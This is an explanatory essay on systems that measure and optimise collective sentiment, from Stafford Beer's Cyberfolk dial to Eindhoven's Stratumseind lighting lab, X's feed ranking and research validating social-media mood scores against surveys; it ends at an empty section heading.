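# What goes wrong when AI optimises a population's measured sentiment

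## What does it mean to optimise a population's measured sentiment?

Measured sentiment is a score that software computes from the feelings people show in their words, faces or voices, usually averaged over a large group such as a city's residents or a platform's users. Optimising it means choosing actions to raise that score. For example, a platform might change what its users see, or a city might change a street's lighting, and keep the changes that raise the average. The idea predates this software. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously register a person's pleasure, as *If you're happy, then we know it* (2009) recounts. In 1972 the British consultant Stafford Beer designed a system to show Chile's government how its people felt while it was speaking to them. Beer's system used no AI and is simple enough to examine in detail.

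### Project Cyberfolk

Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. He went to Chile in November 1971 at the invitation of Fernando Flores, a young engineer in Salvador Allende's socialist government. He worked mainly on a network of telex machines and forecasting software that would help the government manage the industries it was nationalising, according to the historian Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn*. His side project, Cyberfolk, concerned politics rather than production.

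The reasoning behind it appears in a March 1972 paper that Beer later summarised in *Brain of the Firm*. Television let a government address every household daily, but the people could still answer only through parties, representatives and an election every few years. Beer relied on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator can control a system only if it has as many responses available as the system has ways of behaving. He expected that amplifying only the government's side of the conversation would build up pressure until it led to unrest.

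Beer thought opinion polls would not solve this. Whoever writes the questions decides the issues, and people end up seeming to support policies they dislike. Some respondents cannot put their view into words, and others lie because they fear victimisation. So he proposed a dial that people could use without answering questions, which he called an algedonic meter, from the Greek for pain and pleasure. Turning the knob changed both the proportion of "happy" to "unhappy" on a coloured display and an electrical signal. During a broadcast, the voltages from all the meters would add up and drive a large meter in the studio, visible to the speakers and the public.

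Beer proposed using official premises, each with a television set and a properly chosen sample of people, about three to a meter. Popular retellings describe a larger system, with a dial in every living room. P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk* reproduces one by the writer Evgeny Morozov, in which the television networks carry the signals and give the nation's total happiness at any moment.

Very little of this was ever built. Beer's son Simon, an electronic engineer, made ten meters in England, connected by a single loop of wire to a summing meter, and Beer's team took them to Chile. One wall of Cybersyn's operations room was left blank for a national meter. Beer also planned an experiment in a factory, but the government fell before he could run it. In the only trial, about fifteen friends from within the project listened to a lecture and responded with the dials. They quickly learned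 to rig the system, and conspired to alternate good and bad responses to confuse the lecturer. The lecturer still found the experience exciting, and remarked that speakers usually stay calm because they have no idea how the audience is reacting. The trial shows that people who wished the project well could game the dials almost at once, but it was too small, with nothing at stake, to show what strangers would have done during a speech on wages or rationing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), concludes that, apart from a handful of prototypes, the meters were clearly never going to happen.

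Historians have objected mostly to Cybersyn and Beer's general ideas, not to the dial. Newspapers at the time accused the government of running the country by computer. Medina (2012), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, calls the best-known of these reports, in the London *Observer*, damaging and untrue. Her own, narrower criticism, in passages that rhatto copied into *Adds Cybernetics Revolutionaries book summary*, concerns an earlier Beer design, the "Liberty Machine", in which information rather than authority would prompt officials to act. Beer did not explain who would decide what counts as competent information, or how to remove bureaucracy without removing the checks and balances that slow a government down but prevent abuse.

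Cybersyn is an example of the problem. It was designed to protect factories' independence by sending any warning to the factory first, so that managers had time to fix the fault themselves. In practice, according to the passages of Medina's book that Shalizi quotes, staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time. A public mood meter would probably have had the same weakness, because the equipment could not determine what officials were allowed to do with its readings.

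### The parts of the loop

A closed loop is a system whose actions depend on a measurement that those actions then change. It needs sensors, a way of aggregating their readings, a decision rule that connects the aggregate reading to an action, and the action itself. In Cyberfolk the sensors were the dials, and the aggregate was the sum of their voltages. The action was whatever the government said or did next, to which people would respond by turning their dials again. Beer specified the decision rule in the least detail.

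Aggregation discards a good deal of information. Suppose each of ten meters runs from 0 (total disquiet) to 1 (total satisfaction). Five meters at 1 and five at 0 add up to 5, and so do ten meters at 0.5, so a bitterly divided room and an indifferent one produce the same reading. Some aggregation happens before any signal is sent, because three people sharing one knob have to agree on a setting. Summing also had an advantage: nobody in the studio could trace a setting to a person, which answered Beer's worry about victimisation. But it conflicts with his complaint about narrow channels, since one number for a whole nation is about as narrow as a channel gets. Beer would have replied that each person's brain has already weighed up everything that matters to them, and that the needle moves continuously during the broadcast. A speaker can learn from the needle when the audience is displeased,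 but not who is displeased or why.

The same data can be used in three ways, which differ in their decision rule. In monitoring, someone records the reading and nothing depends on it. With a dashboard, a person sees the reading and decides what to do, so they can ask why it fell or judge an unpopular policy worth pursuing anyway. Under automatic control, a program acts on the reading without anyone deciding the particular case, as a thermostat does. Cyberfolk is an example of a dashboard. Cybersyn included a small element of automatic control. If a factory did not clear a problem within an agreed recovery time, the warning would go automatically to the next level of management.

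Shalizi thinks that a completed Cybersyn would also have been an early dashboard, and adds that the politics of a dashboard depend on who sees the information, who decides, and whom they answer to. The boundary between a dashboard and automatic control is not firm, because an official whose promotion depends on the reading may follow it about as faithfully as a program would.

A feedback loop can also form without any official taking part. Beer imagined a team of factory workers who turn their meter down because they are irritated by a shortage of raw materials. As they leave, they see that the total for the whole plant is high. They wonder whether they were hasty and should join the others, or whether management has charmed their workmates and they should campaign. Either way, today's total affects tomorrow's before the boss does anything. Beer welcomed this as a dialogue among the workers.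 It also means that the total partly reflects people's reactions to earlier totals.

Beer worried most about the scheme's timing. People need time to see what a policy will do to them. A government that reacts to every small change in the meter may swing wildly, while a slow one responds to events that are already over. Beer recalled the complaint of a British minister, Richard Crossman, who had taken the blame for his predecessor's foolish decisions and expected his successor to get the credit for his wise ones. A feedback loop that responds to this week's mood will tend to favour policies that please people early and harm them later.

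None of this yet amounts to optimisation. Beer's cybernetics aimed at stability, which means keeping a quantity within tolerable limits. An optimiser has no such resting point. If *mᵢ* is the reading for person *i* and there are *N* people, the population score is the average

*M* = (*m₁* + *m₂* + … + *m_N*) / *N*,

and the optimiser picks whichever available action gives the highest expected value of *M*. What people feel does not occur anywhere in that instruction. It matters only so far as it affects the readings, and the readings may become a worse guide to it once they are the target, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

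### What people feel, what they show and how their lives go

Descriptions of Beer's dial disagree about what it was for. Beer presented it as an attempt to measure what Aristotle called eudemony, a state of general well-being. In the extracts that rhatto collected, Medina describes it as a gauge of how happy Chileans were with their government. Morozov says it registered raw pleasure and pain. These can differ completely, since someone with toothache may be delighted with the government. Any discussion of mood-sensing systems needs separate words for the things they might track, and one invented case is enough to show the differences.

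Suppose a woman's father died two months ago. She is cheerful at work, and she posts a joke and a photograph from a colleague's birthday party, but she cries at home most evenings. Her *felt affect*, the emotions and moods she experiences, is mostly grief, with some real amusement at the party. Her *expressed affect* is what she shows of her feelings in words, face, voice or posture, sincerely or not. It includes both her cheerfulness in public and her crying at home, which no sensor picks up.

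*Measured sentiment* is the score a system computes from the part of a person's expression that it can access. Suppose it gives a woman's cheerful post 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and includes that score in the average for her city. The score is right for the post, but it is a mistake to read the average as a measure of how the city feels.

*Life satisfaction* is her own judgement of how her life is going, usually on a survey scale from 0 to 10. The best-known version is Cantril's Ladder, which asks people to picture a ladder running from the worst possible life to the best and say which rung they are on. She might well answer 7, because her marriage and her work are good and she does not think mourning her father means her life has gone wrong. According to Limn's *The Origins of Happiness*, no other measure of subjective wellbeing has been used so widely in so stable a form for so long,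 though critics have long found it too simple. *If you're happy, then we know it* points out that survey respondents misreport and misremember their feelings in front of an interviewer, and behave differently when they know that someone is studying them.

*Wellbeing* is how well her life goes for her, and philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain, so these months are bad for her. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what she wants, so her father's death lowers her wellbeing even in the hours when she has forgotten it. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for her whether or not she enjoys or wants them, and the love behind her grief may be one of them. On all of these views, the 0.8 is at best indirect evidence of her wellbeing.

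Suppose the platform now tries to raise her score by showing her more jokes. She shares more of them, and the score of her posts rises to 0.9. It would be 0.9 whether the distraction helped her or she cried just as much as before. Now suppose instead that a friend persuades her to write openly about her father, and this is the first thing to make the evenings easier. Her measured sentiment drops even though her felt affect improves, so a system built to maximise the score would register the friend's advice as a failure.

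### What AI changes

People used Beer's dial to send the government a message, and they could choose not to send one. Two kinds of software do not need that cooperation. *Sentiment analysis* scores text as positive or negative or by emotion, and it can work on a remark meant for friends. *Emotion recognition* infers emotions from bodily signals such as faces, voices or heart rate, and it can work on a face in a station. People who do not know they are being measured cannot plot against the measurement as Beer's fifteen friends did, which makes it more accurate. But they also cannot correct it, whereas the grieving woman could have turned a dial to "unhappy" if she had had one.

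Software can also measure sentiment continuously, scoring posts day and night, whereas a survey samples people now and then and Cyberfolk would have run only for the length of a broadcast. An operator can make a change in the morning and check its effect by the evening. This makes it practical to raise the score by trial and error, without understanding why a particular change worked. Cost is hardly an obstacle any more. Shalizi notes that the Cybersyn software, which once needed a mainframe, would now run easily on anyone's phone.

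The largest difference is that software can respond to each person separately. Beer's wire added the voltages together and kept no record of who had set which dial, and everybody watched the same broadcast. Software that scores people one at a time before averaging can keep the individual scores. It can then show each person something different, check how that person reacts and adjust again, with no official in between. Systems now in use vary a great deal in how far they do this. Beer saw a cruder form of the danger in computerised polling, which he objected to partly because it could become a giant teaching machine for conditioning the public. He believed that his meter avoided this, and he had some grounds for thinking so because it used one needle and a live speaker. Those grounds do not apply to a program that can run a separate loop for every member of the audience.

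## Which systems sense collective mood and act on it today?

Most systems that sense a crowd's mood today are dashboards, which leave any action to a person. Systems that sense a whole population's mood and act on it automatically are rare or undocumented. The closest example is the feed of the social network X, which chooses posts for each user without human involvement. But the feed responds to what people click on, and X has published no measure of how they feel.

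| System | Sensor | Target | Action, and who decides | How far the loop is closed | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable street lighting in Eindhoven, 2014–2018 | Cameras, microphones, crowd counts, human observers | A better atmosphere and less aggression | Researchers and control-room staff change the lamps | A person sits between reading and action | Small, uncertain rise in observers' ratings; no measurable effect on aggression |
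| CityPulse police alerts on the same street, 2015–2017 | The same sensors, plus tweets | Early warning of trouble | Software proposes an alert and a person approves it | Partly closed; automatic alerts stayed a plan | Detected a fight in progress, predicted none |
| X's "For You" feed | Likes, replies, blocks and other actions | The highest weighted sum of predicted actions | Software ranks the posts | Closed, separately for each user | No mood reading in X's description of its code |
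| Tiandy's police camera, 2026 | Video of people standing still | Spotting abnormal vital signs in detainees | Officers respond to a coloured warning | Open; the camera only informs | The company's own accuracy figure |

### A nightlife street in Eindhoven

Stratumseind is a street of about fifty bars, cafés and clubs in the centre of Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. Visitor numbers fell after about 2010, and the municipality blamed crime and vandalism. In 2013 it began a renewal project with the police, bar owners, building owners and several breweries. The project aimed to attract more visitors, get them to stay longer and spend more, and reduce the cost of vandalism, policing and health care (Galič, 2024, *Atmospheric Profiling and Surveillance in the Stratumseind Living Lab*). A living lab opened in 2014 as the research part of the project, where companies and universities could test equipment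 on ordinary people during a night out.

A better mood on the street was therefore a means to an end. The municipality's planning documents also raised the opposite use of the technology, livening people up when the street was too quiet. A crowd that stayed late and drank heavily would have met several of the project's aims, regardless of how people felt the next morning.

Vlassenrood (2018), who helped to catalogue the city's sensors for an exhibition, describes the equipment. At five places, cameras counted people entering and leaving, and other devices measured the level and direction of sound. At one end of the street, software estimated the stress in people's voices, and a "sound camera" with 64 tiny microphones turned noise into an image. Cameras there also tracked how people walked, in the hope of detecting aggression. Wi-Fi trackers that could have shown where people were gathering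 were switched off because the lab had found no satisfactory way to anonymise the data. Security Delta's *Stratumseind*, a project page from a Dutch network of security organisations, adds that developers were working on software to recognise a clenched fist moving through the air.

The lab also collected information from other sources. The police sent a weekly list of incidents, the breweries reported their deliveries, and Vodafone supplied, a week late, a breakdown of where visitors came from. The lab's data also included weather readings, a count of cars in a nearby car park, and a calendar that included full moons and final exams.

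Much of this data describes the setting and reveals little about anyone's mood, and much of it arrived far too late to guide a decision on a Saturday night. The lab did use sentiment analysis in the strict sense, with software that classified tweets mentioning the street, its bars or a well-known bartender as positive, negative or neutral. But people seldom tweeted about Stratumseind, and the software scored the vast majority of their tweets as neutral, so the researchers could draw no statistically significant conclusions. The remaining signals were voices, movement and noise. Software might infer tension from these, but it could hardly tell an angry shout from a happy one without further evidence.

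### Who changed the lights?

Two parts of the living lab were meant to act on these readings. CityPulse, which the technology companies Atos and Intel ran with the municipality and the police, looked for unusual patterns in the data and checked them against other information, such as whether there had been a football match that day. It would then choose one of four notifications for the police, from "nothing wrong" to "high risk situation". If the atmosphere was bad but not too dangerous, the system could first change the colour and pulsation of the street lights, and call the police only if that failed.

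The lighting came from De-escalate, a project that Eindhoven University of Technology and Philips led from 2014 to 2018. Its researchers planned to look for correlations between people's stress and factors such as the weather or football results. Predictions of stress would then trigger the lighting to keep stress at "acceptable levels". Galič points out that it is unclear what counted as acceptable. The system would have been a regulator of the kind Beer had in mind, rather than an optimiser that kept trying to make the street calmer.

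Galič illustrates the design with an invented couple, Bart and Marloes, who quarrel outside a rock bar and break a glass or two. The system rates the situation as low risk and does not alert the police, but starts a slow pulse of bright light. The couple become more aware of how they are behaving, calm down and make up. The example describes what the designers hoped would happen, not an observed result.

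According to descriptions of the working equipment, people controlled it. Antal Haans, the psychologist responsible for the university's lighting research, explained in *Light psychology in the wild*, an article on the university's news site Cursor, that either the new LED lamps followed a preset programme or someone adjusted them from a command centre in a former courthouse. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a visual essay by Figueiredo and Agyin on the city's sensors, counts 22 adjustable lamp posts and also places the controls in the courthouse. According to Vlassenrood, the university programmed the lighting and recorded its levels and colours.

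*Smart cities and the architecture of security* (Schuilenburg and Peeters, 2018) gives the strongest hint of a direct connection between the data and the lighting. It says the purpose was to change the light when, for instance, the street became more crowded. But crowding is not a mood, and the paper also describes people watching the data on screens in a control room. Security Delta refers to automatic warnings as something for the future. CityPulse's developers intended it to eventually alert the police by itself, but it never reached that stage, and a person still had to approve every notification.

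None of these accounts describes a mood reading changing the lights without a human decision. The automatic version of Stratumseind appears to have remained a plan. The obstacle was probably measuring mood rather than linking a sensor to an automatic response, because Eindhoven also has boards that count passing cyclists and show them encouraging messages. The researchers on Stratumseind first had to find out whether anyone could measure an atmosphere at all.

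### What the field studies found

De-escalate's researchers defined atmosphere as people's attitudes, mood, behaviour and interactions with each other and with their surroundings. Police officers and bar staff already used the word, and often said they could feel trouble coming. A member of the team told Schuilenburg and a colleague that atmosphere seemed to strongly affect people's behaviour, including mild aggression, and that their behaviour seemed to shape the atmosphere in turn. If so, a small change in the surroundings at the right moment might stop a bad evening from getting worse.

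Light seemed a promising way to make such a change. Earlier research had linked dim, warm light with lower arousal, and slowly pulsing orange light with calmer breathing. Other studies suggested that bright light makes people more aware of themselves and so better at controlling their behaviour, while darkness makes them feel anonymous. So dimming a street might both relax people and loosen their inhibitions, and only a trial on the street could show which effect was stronger.

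The trial was difficult to run. Haans told Cursor that laboratory studies of aggression, which might measure how hard someone hits a punching bag, are not very realistic. But on a real street, noise and many other things vary along with the light. Researchers can separate these influences with enough measurements, though he thought there were too few incidents for reliable statistics. His students spent whole nights on the street, and incidents always seemed to happen when they were somewhere else.

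A rough calculation supports him. An Amnesty International article gives figures from Tinus Kanters, who led the living lab for the municipality. Eindhoven had about 800 nightlife incidents a year, 95% of them on Stratumseind, and half were violent, ranging from insults to blows. Stratumseind therefore had about 15 incidents a weekend, among some 15,000 visitors. If incidents happen independently, chance alone will typically move the weekend total up or down by about four. Lighting that prevented one incident in ten would lower it by only one and a half. To detect that reliably, researchers would need around a hundred weekends under each type of lighting, old and new, or nearly four years in total. They would need longer still because weather, exams and football also affect the number of incidents.

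Measuring the atmosphere itself avoided this problem, since every night has an atmosphere even if nobody fights. Indre Kalinauskaite, a doctoral student, told Cursor's *Home Stretch* that she observed the street for two six-month periods, several nights a week until the early hours. She recorded her observations on a tablet. Even a single observer can change how people behave. One man decided that she was an undercover police officer, assured her that he had mended his ways, and unzipped his jacket to show that he was carrying nothing illegal.

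Kalinauskaite and her colleagues found that they could not easily capture the atmosphere by recording specific behaviours or giving visitors questionnaires. They succeeded when observers answered a fixed list of more subjective questions about the atmosphere. The observers' answers were consistent with each other and correctly showed when most problems occurred, around one in the morning.

This is good evidence that the ratings tracked something real, but weaker evidence that they could have guided a control system. Trouble tends to start at one o'clock, so the time alone is enough to predict it, and a useful warning would have to distinguish bad nights from ordinary ones. The street was full of cameras and microphones, but the best sensor was a person who stood there and formed an impression, which is a difficulty for automation. An observer's rating is also a judgement of expressed affect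 and of the scene as a whole, so it does not reveal what any particular visitor felt.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the colour of the street lighting. Observers reported a somewhat better atmosphere when the light was slightly warmer, or redder. Kalinauskaite told Cursor that this was not rock-solid evidence but a starting point for later studies. The observers were standing under the same lamps as the crowd, so the warmer light may have improved the crowd's mood or only the observers' impression of it, and it is impossible to tell which from their ratings alone. Kalinauskaite's dissertation, *Atmosphere ON / aggression OFF* (2018), is about the concept and measurement of atmosphere.

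Nobody showed that the lights reduced aggression. Kanters told an interviewer in 2017 that the team had expected the light to influence the atmosphere, but in practice it had not, and any effect was hardly measurable. Incidents were falling, he said, but so was the number of visitors. His account is compatible with Kalinauskaite's result, because a street can look slightly more pleasant without having fewer fights. Figueiredo and Agyin report that the experiment ended earlier, with the lab giving up on the lights after a few months because the results were inconclusive and moving on to test the smell of oranges. Security Delta states as fact that adjusting the colour and intensity of the light changes people's moods, which is more than the experiment supports.

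Critics of the project have mostly written about its ambitions. Schuilenburg and Peeters see in it a kind of power that works by pleasing people instead of forbidding things. They borrow Michel Foucault's image of the shepherd, who both cares for a flock and steers it, and they worry that private companies will remove the spontaneity and mild chaos from public space. Galič stresses that the lab did not need to know who anyone was. It tried to manage the street as a whole, and could ignore small offences so long as the general atmosphere stayed good enough for people to keep spending. Both arguments are reasonable accounts of what such systems are for, and Galič's also explains why rules that protect identifiable individuals may fit them badly. But to say that the lamps in Eindhoven steered the collective mood is to claim a larger effect on people than anyone measured.

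### X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, automates the step that Eindhoven left to people. In January 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code that selects which posts users see, and the company then released it, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. X updated the code on 15 May. An accompanying document describes the system (X, 2026).

When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software collects recent posts from accounts they follow and adds posts from strangers that resemble what they have engaged with before. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts with words that the user has muted. A model then estimates how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions on each post. The actions include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video and lingering on the post, as well as four unfavourable ones: marking it "not interested",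 muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. If *pₖ* is the estimated probability of action *k*, and *wₖ* is the weight that X gives to that action, the post's score is

*S* = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *w₁₅p₁₅*.

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as preventing one author from filling the feed, the software shows the posts with the highest scores. What the user does next becomes part of the history used for the next predictions. This closed loop runs separately for every user, and no one decides individual cases.

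No term in the sum refers to mood or tone. Tone can still affect the score by changing how people respond, and whether it raises or lowers the score depends on the weights. Suppose a like is worth 1, a reply 5 and a block −50. A cheerful post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a block scores 0.125. An insulting post with a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a block scores 0.19, so it ranks higher because it is more likely to get replies. If a block is worth −150 instead, the cheerful post scores 0.075 and the insulting one −0.01. These numbers are invented. X's description gives no values for the real weights, so we can't tell from it whether the feed favours cheerful or insulting posts.

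In late December 2024, Musk asked X users to post more "positive, beautiful or informative content". On 4 January 2025, he announced a coming change to the algorithm to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". He wrote that too much negativity was increasing the time people spent on X but not the time they did not regret. Social Media Today (2025), which reproduced these posts, noted that the algorithm had not yet changed and that Musk showed no sign of following his own advice.

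The goal is interesting because it reflects the fact that time spent on a platform is a poor guide to whether people are glad they spent it there. But pursuing it requires measuring regret, which is not among the fifteen actions. The prediction that someone will linger on a post doesn't distinguish time they enjoyed from time they regret. "Not interested" and the mute button capture some regret, but only when a user notices it and reacts. Measuring it directly would require asking people afterwards, and X's description doesn't mention doing so.

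Marketing blogs go further and claim that Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, pushes down posts with a negative tone. Musk has announced an intention in that direction on X, but neither his posts nor X's description of the code confirms that such a rule exists. The name may have caused some of the confusion. X calls its ranking model "Grok-based" because its design is adapted from Grok-1, but the model predicts what users will do. A separate service called Grox classifies the content of posts. X says it uses Grox to detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce the platform's policies, and does not mention tone.

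X also says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system, which is evidence against a hand-written penalty for gloomy posts. A learned penalty is harder to rule out, because if users tend to mute people who complain, the model may learn to predict this and rank complaints lower without anyone having told it to. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, warns that the new code is less transparent than it first seems. Earlier versions openly contained preferences for Musk's own posts, but a trained model now selects posts, and the source code doesn't show what that model has learned. The May update included a small trained model that outsiders can run, but testing it would not settle how the full-sized model treats sad posts.

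X therefore has the automatic machinery that Stratumseind lacked, but its published scoring does not include mood, which was a focus of Stratumseind. Adding it would take little new engineering. A platform that already scores posts for spam could also score them for sentiment and add the result to the sum as a sixteenth term. Experiments can test whether this would change what users feel or only what they see.

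### Police stations, offices and governments

Police equipment is closer to Cyberfolk's dashboard, except that nobody holds a dial. At a police technology exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, Chinese companies showed devices that they said could assess suspects' physical health, mental state and level of risk (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). One device, a camera from the surveillance company Tiandy, estimates the heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow of up to six people at once after they stand in front of it for about ten seconds. A screen shows the results beside each person's live image and highlights abnormal readings in yellow or red.

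Tiandy recommends the camera for the area where people wait for interrogation, where four cameras could cover two dozen detainees. The company says its results are more than 90% accurate, but that figure is for vital signs. Inferring emotions from them is a further step, and it is doubtful here because innocent people can also have a fast pulse while they wait for the police to question them. The system monitors individuals rather than averaging their readings into a group mood, and an officer decides how to respond. It can also monitor the police by flagging a detainee left unattended or an interrogation with only one officer present. An exhibition shows what companies hope to sell, so it is no evidence of how many police stations use the system or what happens when they do.

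The evidence from workplaces is even thinner. Patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in collecting information about workers' emotions, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). Because a patent can protect an idea that nobody has built, these records establish only that large companies have thought about sensing how their staff or their customers' staff feel. They do not establish that any manager receives the readings, let alone that software acts on them.

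First-hand documentation of a working sentiment dashboard is hard to find for national governments, and the best example here is Eindhoven's local one. Security Delta describes an information centre where staff could follow all the street's data in real time. It also sets out the principle, which Beer would have liked, that public space belongs to the people of the city, so the raw data about it should be public too.

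Practice fell some way short of this. Vlassenrood found that only the visitor numbers and sound levels from Stratumseind were on the city's open data site, with too little context for outsiders to understand them. Until at least late 2017, the street had no sign telling visitors that it was a laboratory. Beer had wanted everyone to see his needle, but in Eindhoven only the people in the control room could see all the readings taken from people on the street.

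## How well does social media text show how a population feels?

Scores computed from social media posts can track a population's mood from day to day or week to week, at least while something big is happening. They are much less reliable for showing which places or people are happier. Researchers usually test such a score by asking people how they feel and calculating the correlation, *r*, between the answers and the score. An *r* of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative *r* means one tends to fall as the other rises. Survey answers are an imperfect record of feelings too, but people at least give them in response to a question about how they feel.

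### From posts to a daily score

The first step in building a score is choosing the posts. In *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021), Garcia, Pellert and colleagues analysed about 1.5 billion tweets from users whom Brandwatch, a commercial data service, had located in the United Kingdom. They excluded retweets, accounts with fewer than 100 followers (to avoid spammers and bots) and accounts with more than 100,000 (to avoid news media and large organisations).

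Software then scores each post. The simplest method counts words from a list, such as the lists for sadness or positive emotion in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used set of dictionaries. In an example from *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19* (Metzler, Pellert and Garcia, 2022), a 25-word tweet that includes the word "anxiety" scores 4% for anxiety. With short posts, researchers often calculate only the share of posts that contain at least one listed word. Anyone can check how a score was calculated, but the method largely ignores context, so "not happy" may count as happy.

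A trained model takes context into account. It first learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in large amounts of text, then learns from posts that people have labelled with emotions. But people can't easily see why it gave a post a particular label.

More recently, researchers have used language models to rate posts directly. Iacus, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index*, used a small version of Meta's Llama model to rate 2.6 billion American tweets on 46 aspects of a good life, such as happiness, loneliness and purpose. For each aspect that applies to a tweet, the model's rating is low, medium or high, coded as −1, 0.5 and 1. Its accuracy was 29% at first, but rose to between 76% and 88% on unseen tweets after the researchers trained it on examples that people had checked. Without such training, large models tended to miss aspects that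 applied, while small models tended to add aspects that did not. The twelve human coders rejected wrong labels from a set that several models had proposed, so the labels treated as correct may omit aspects that all the models missed.

Measured sentiment depends a good deal on the method used. Iacus and colleagues compared their happiness ratings with a sentiment index that a different model had produced from the same tweets, and the correlation was 0.62. The two measures shared only about 39% of their variation, and differences in who was posting can't explain the rest because both used the same tweets.

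The next step is averaging. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, measured each day's level of positive expression, *P*, and negative expression, *N*, in Austrian posts, and compared them with their averages in an earlier period, *P₀* and *N₀*. The day's score was

*M* = (*P* − *P₀*) / *P₀* − (*N* − *N₀*) / *N₀*.

Suppose that 5% of words are usually positive and 2% negative. On a day when these figures are 5.5% and 2.2%, both terms equal 0.1 and *M* is 0, so an unusually emotional day gets the same score as an ordinary one. The researchers calculated *M* with a word list and again with a trained model, averaged the two, and smoothed the result over three days.

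The American index instead averages only the tweets in which an aspect appears. Suppose that 10 of a county's 1,000 tweets express happiness, and each scores 1. The county's happiness score is then 1. In another county, 500 of 1,000 tweets are about happiness, 400 scoring 1 and 100 scoring −1, so its score is 0.6. The first county scores higher even though far fewer of its tweets express happiness. The dataset also gives the share of tweets that mention each aspect, so a careful user would notice the difference, but someone who looked only at the headline score would miss it.

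Finally, researchers can correct for who posts. Garcia and colleagues found that men wrote about 64% of the British tweets whose author's gender they could identify, so they scored men and women separately and gave each group equal weight. If 6% of men's tweets and 8% of women's expressed sadness, the raw figure would be 6.7% and the corrected one 7%. But they could identify the author's gender for only 55% of tweets, and weighting cannot show how people who do not post feel.

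### Evidence that the scores follow mood

From 11 to 30 November 2020, the Austrian newspaper Der Standard asked readers below every article on its website whether their mood the previous day had been good or bad. Readers answered 268,128 times. Pellert and colleagues compared the daily share of good answers with the sentiment score of posts in the newspaper's discussion forum and found a correlation of 0.93. Daily changes in the score accounted for 70% of the variation in daily changes in reported mood.

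The team had also registered a prediction that Austrian tweets would correlate with the survey, and they did, at 0.63. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the researchers included accounts with more followers and compared each day's survey answers with the next day's tweets, but neither change was in the registered plan.

These correlations are very high, but the conditions were favourable. The forum users and survey respondents read the same newspaper and lived through the same lockdown. Twenty days of data, smoothed over three days, contain only about seven separate periods. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the agreement may have arisen because posts affected readers' moods. Still, readers could answer the survey without a forum account, so the posts seem to have reflected the mood of many people who never posted.

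Garcia and colleagues ran a longer and harder test. Each week, the polling company YouGov asks about 2,000 people, chosen to represent the British population, which of twelve emotions they have felt. The researchers compared these answers with two years of tweets. They registered their predictions partway through, so the rest of the study tested the method on tweets posted after the predictions were made.

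| Emotion in the survey | Scoring method | *r*, June 2019 to October 2020 | *r*, November 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Trained model | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Trained model | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Trained model | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The measure of sadness still worked well in the second period, and so did the measure of happiness when a trained model scored the text. The word list for positive emotion failed, contrary to what Metzler and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that the list is too broad, since it includes words such as "handsome", "yummy" and "bonus".

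Garcia and colleagues argue that their correlations are about as high as those between two surveys of the same thing. In the 2020 American election, for example, parallel weekly polls correlated at 0.66 on support for Joe Biden and 0.53 on support for Donald Trump. This comparison makes the tweets look somewhat better than they are. If support for a candidate hardly changes, most of the movement in both polls is sampling error, and even two excellent polls will correlate weakly. Fear was easier to track because it changed enormously when the pandemic began.

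It is also unclear whose feelings the tweets express. Tweets with sad words were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person, and those with fearful words were 62% more likely, so users may be describing the feelings of people around them as well as their own. That would help explain how tweets from such an unrepresentative group could track the feelings of the whole country, but it would also mean that the score partly reflects users' impressions of how other people feel.

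Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, trained a language model on each week's tweets from 21,576 British users and then asked it YouGov's question, instead of scoring tweets one by one. They trained a separate adapter for each of 35 weeks, from November 2019 to June 2020. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a model while its original ones stay fixed. With each week's adapter switched on, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, such as "happy" after the words "I felt".

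The results tracked the survey well on how scared, sad, happy, frustrated, bored and energetic people felt. As a check, the researchers also trained adapters on known mixtures of happy and sad tweets, and the answers changed almost in proportion to the mixture. The method did slightly worse than an ordinary emotion classifier where they could compare the two, but it lets researchers put any survey question to the model without first collecting labelled examples.

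But it failed badly on one emotion, optimism. Its estimate tended to rise when fewer people told YouGov that they felt optimistic, and the ordinary classifier's did too. Metzler and colleagues had earlier suggested that people may use positive words to reassure each other, perhaps especially when things are bad, which would produce this pattern. Ahnert and colleagues also found a second peak of fear around 1 June 2020 that does not appear in the survey. They suspect that more worried people were tweeting, or that people express fear differently on Twitter. The Black Lives Matter protests may have contributed, since Metzler and colleagues ended one of their analyses in early May to exclude tweets about the protests.

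### Misleading results across places and people

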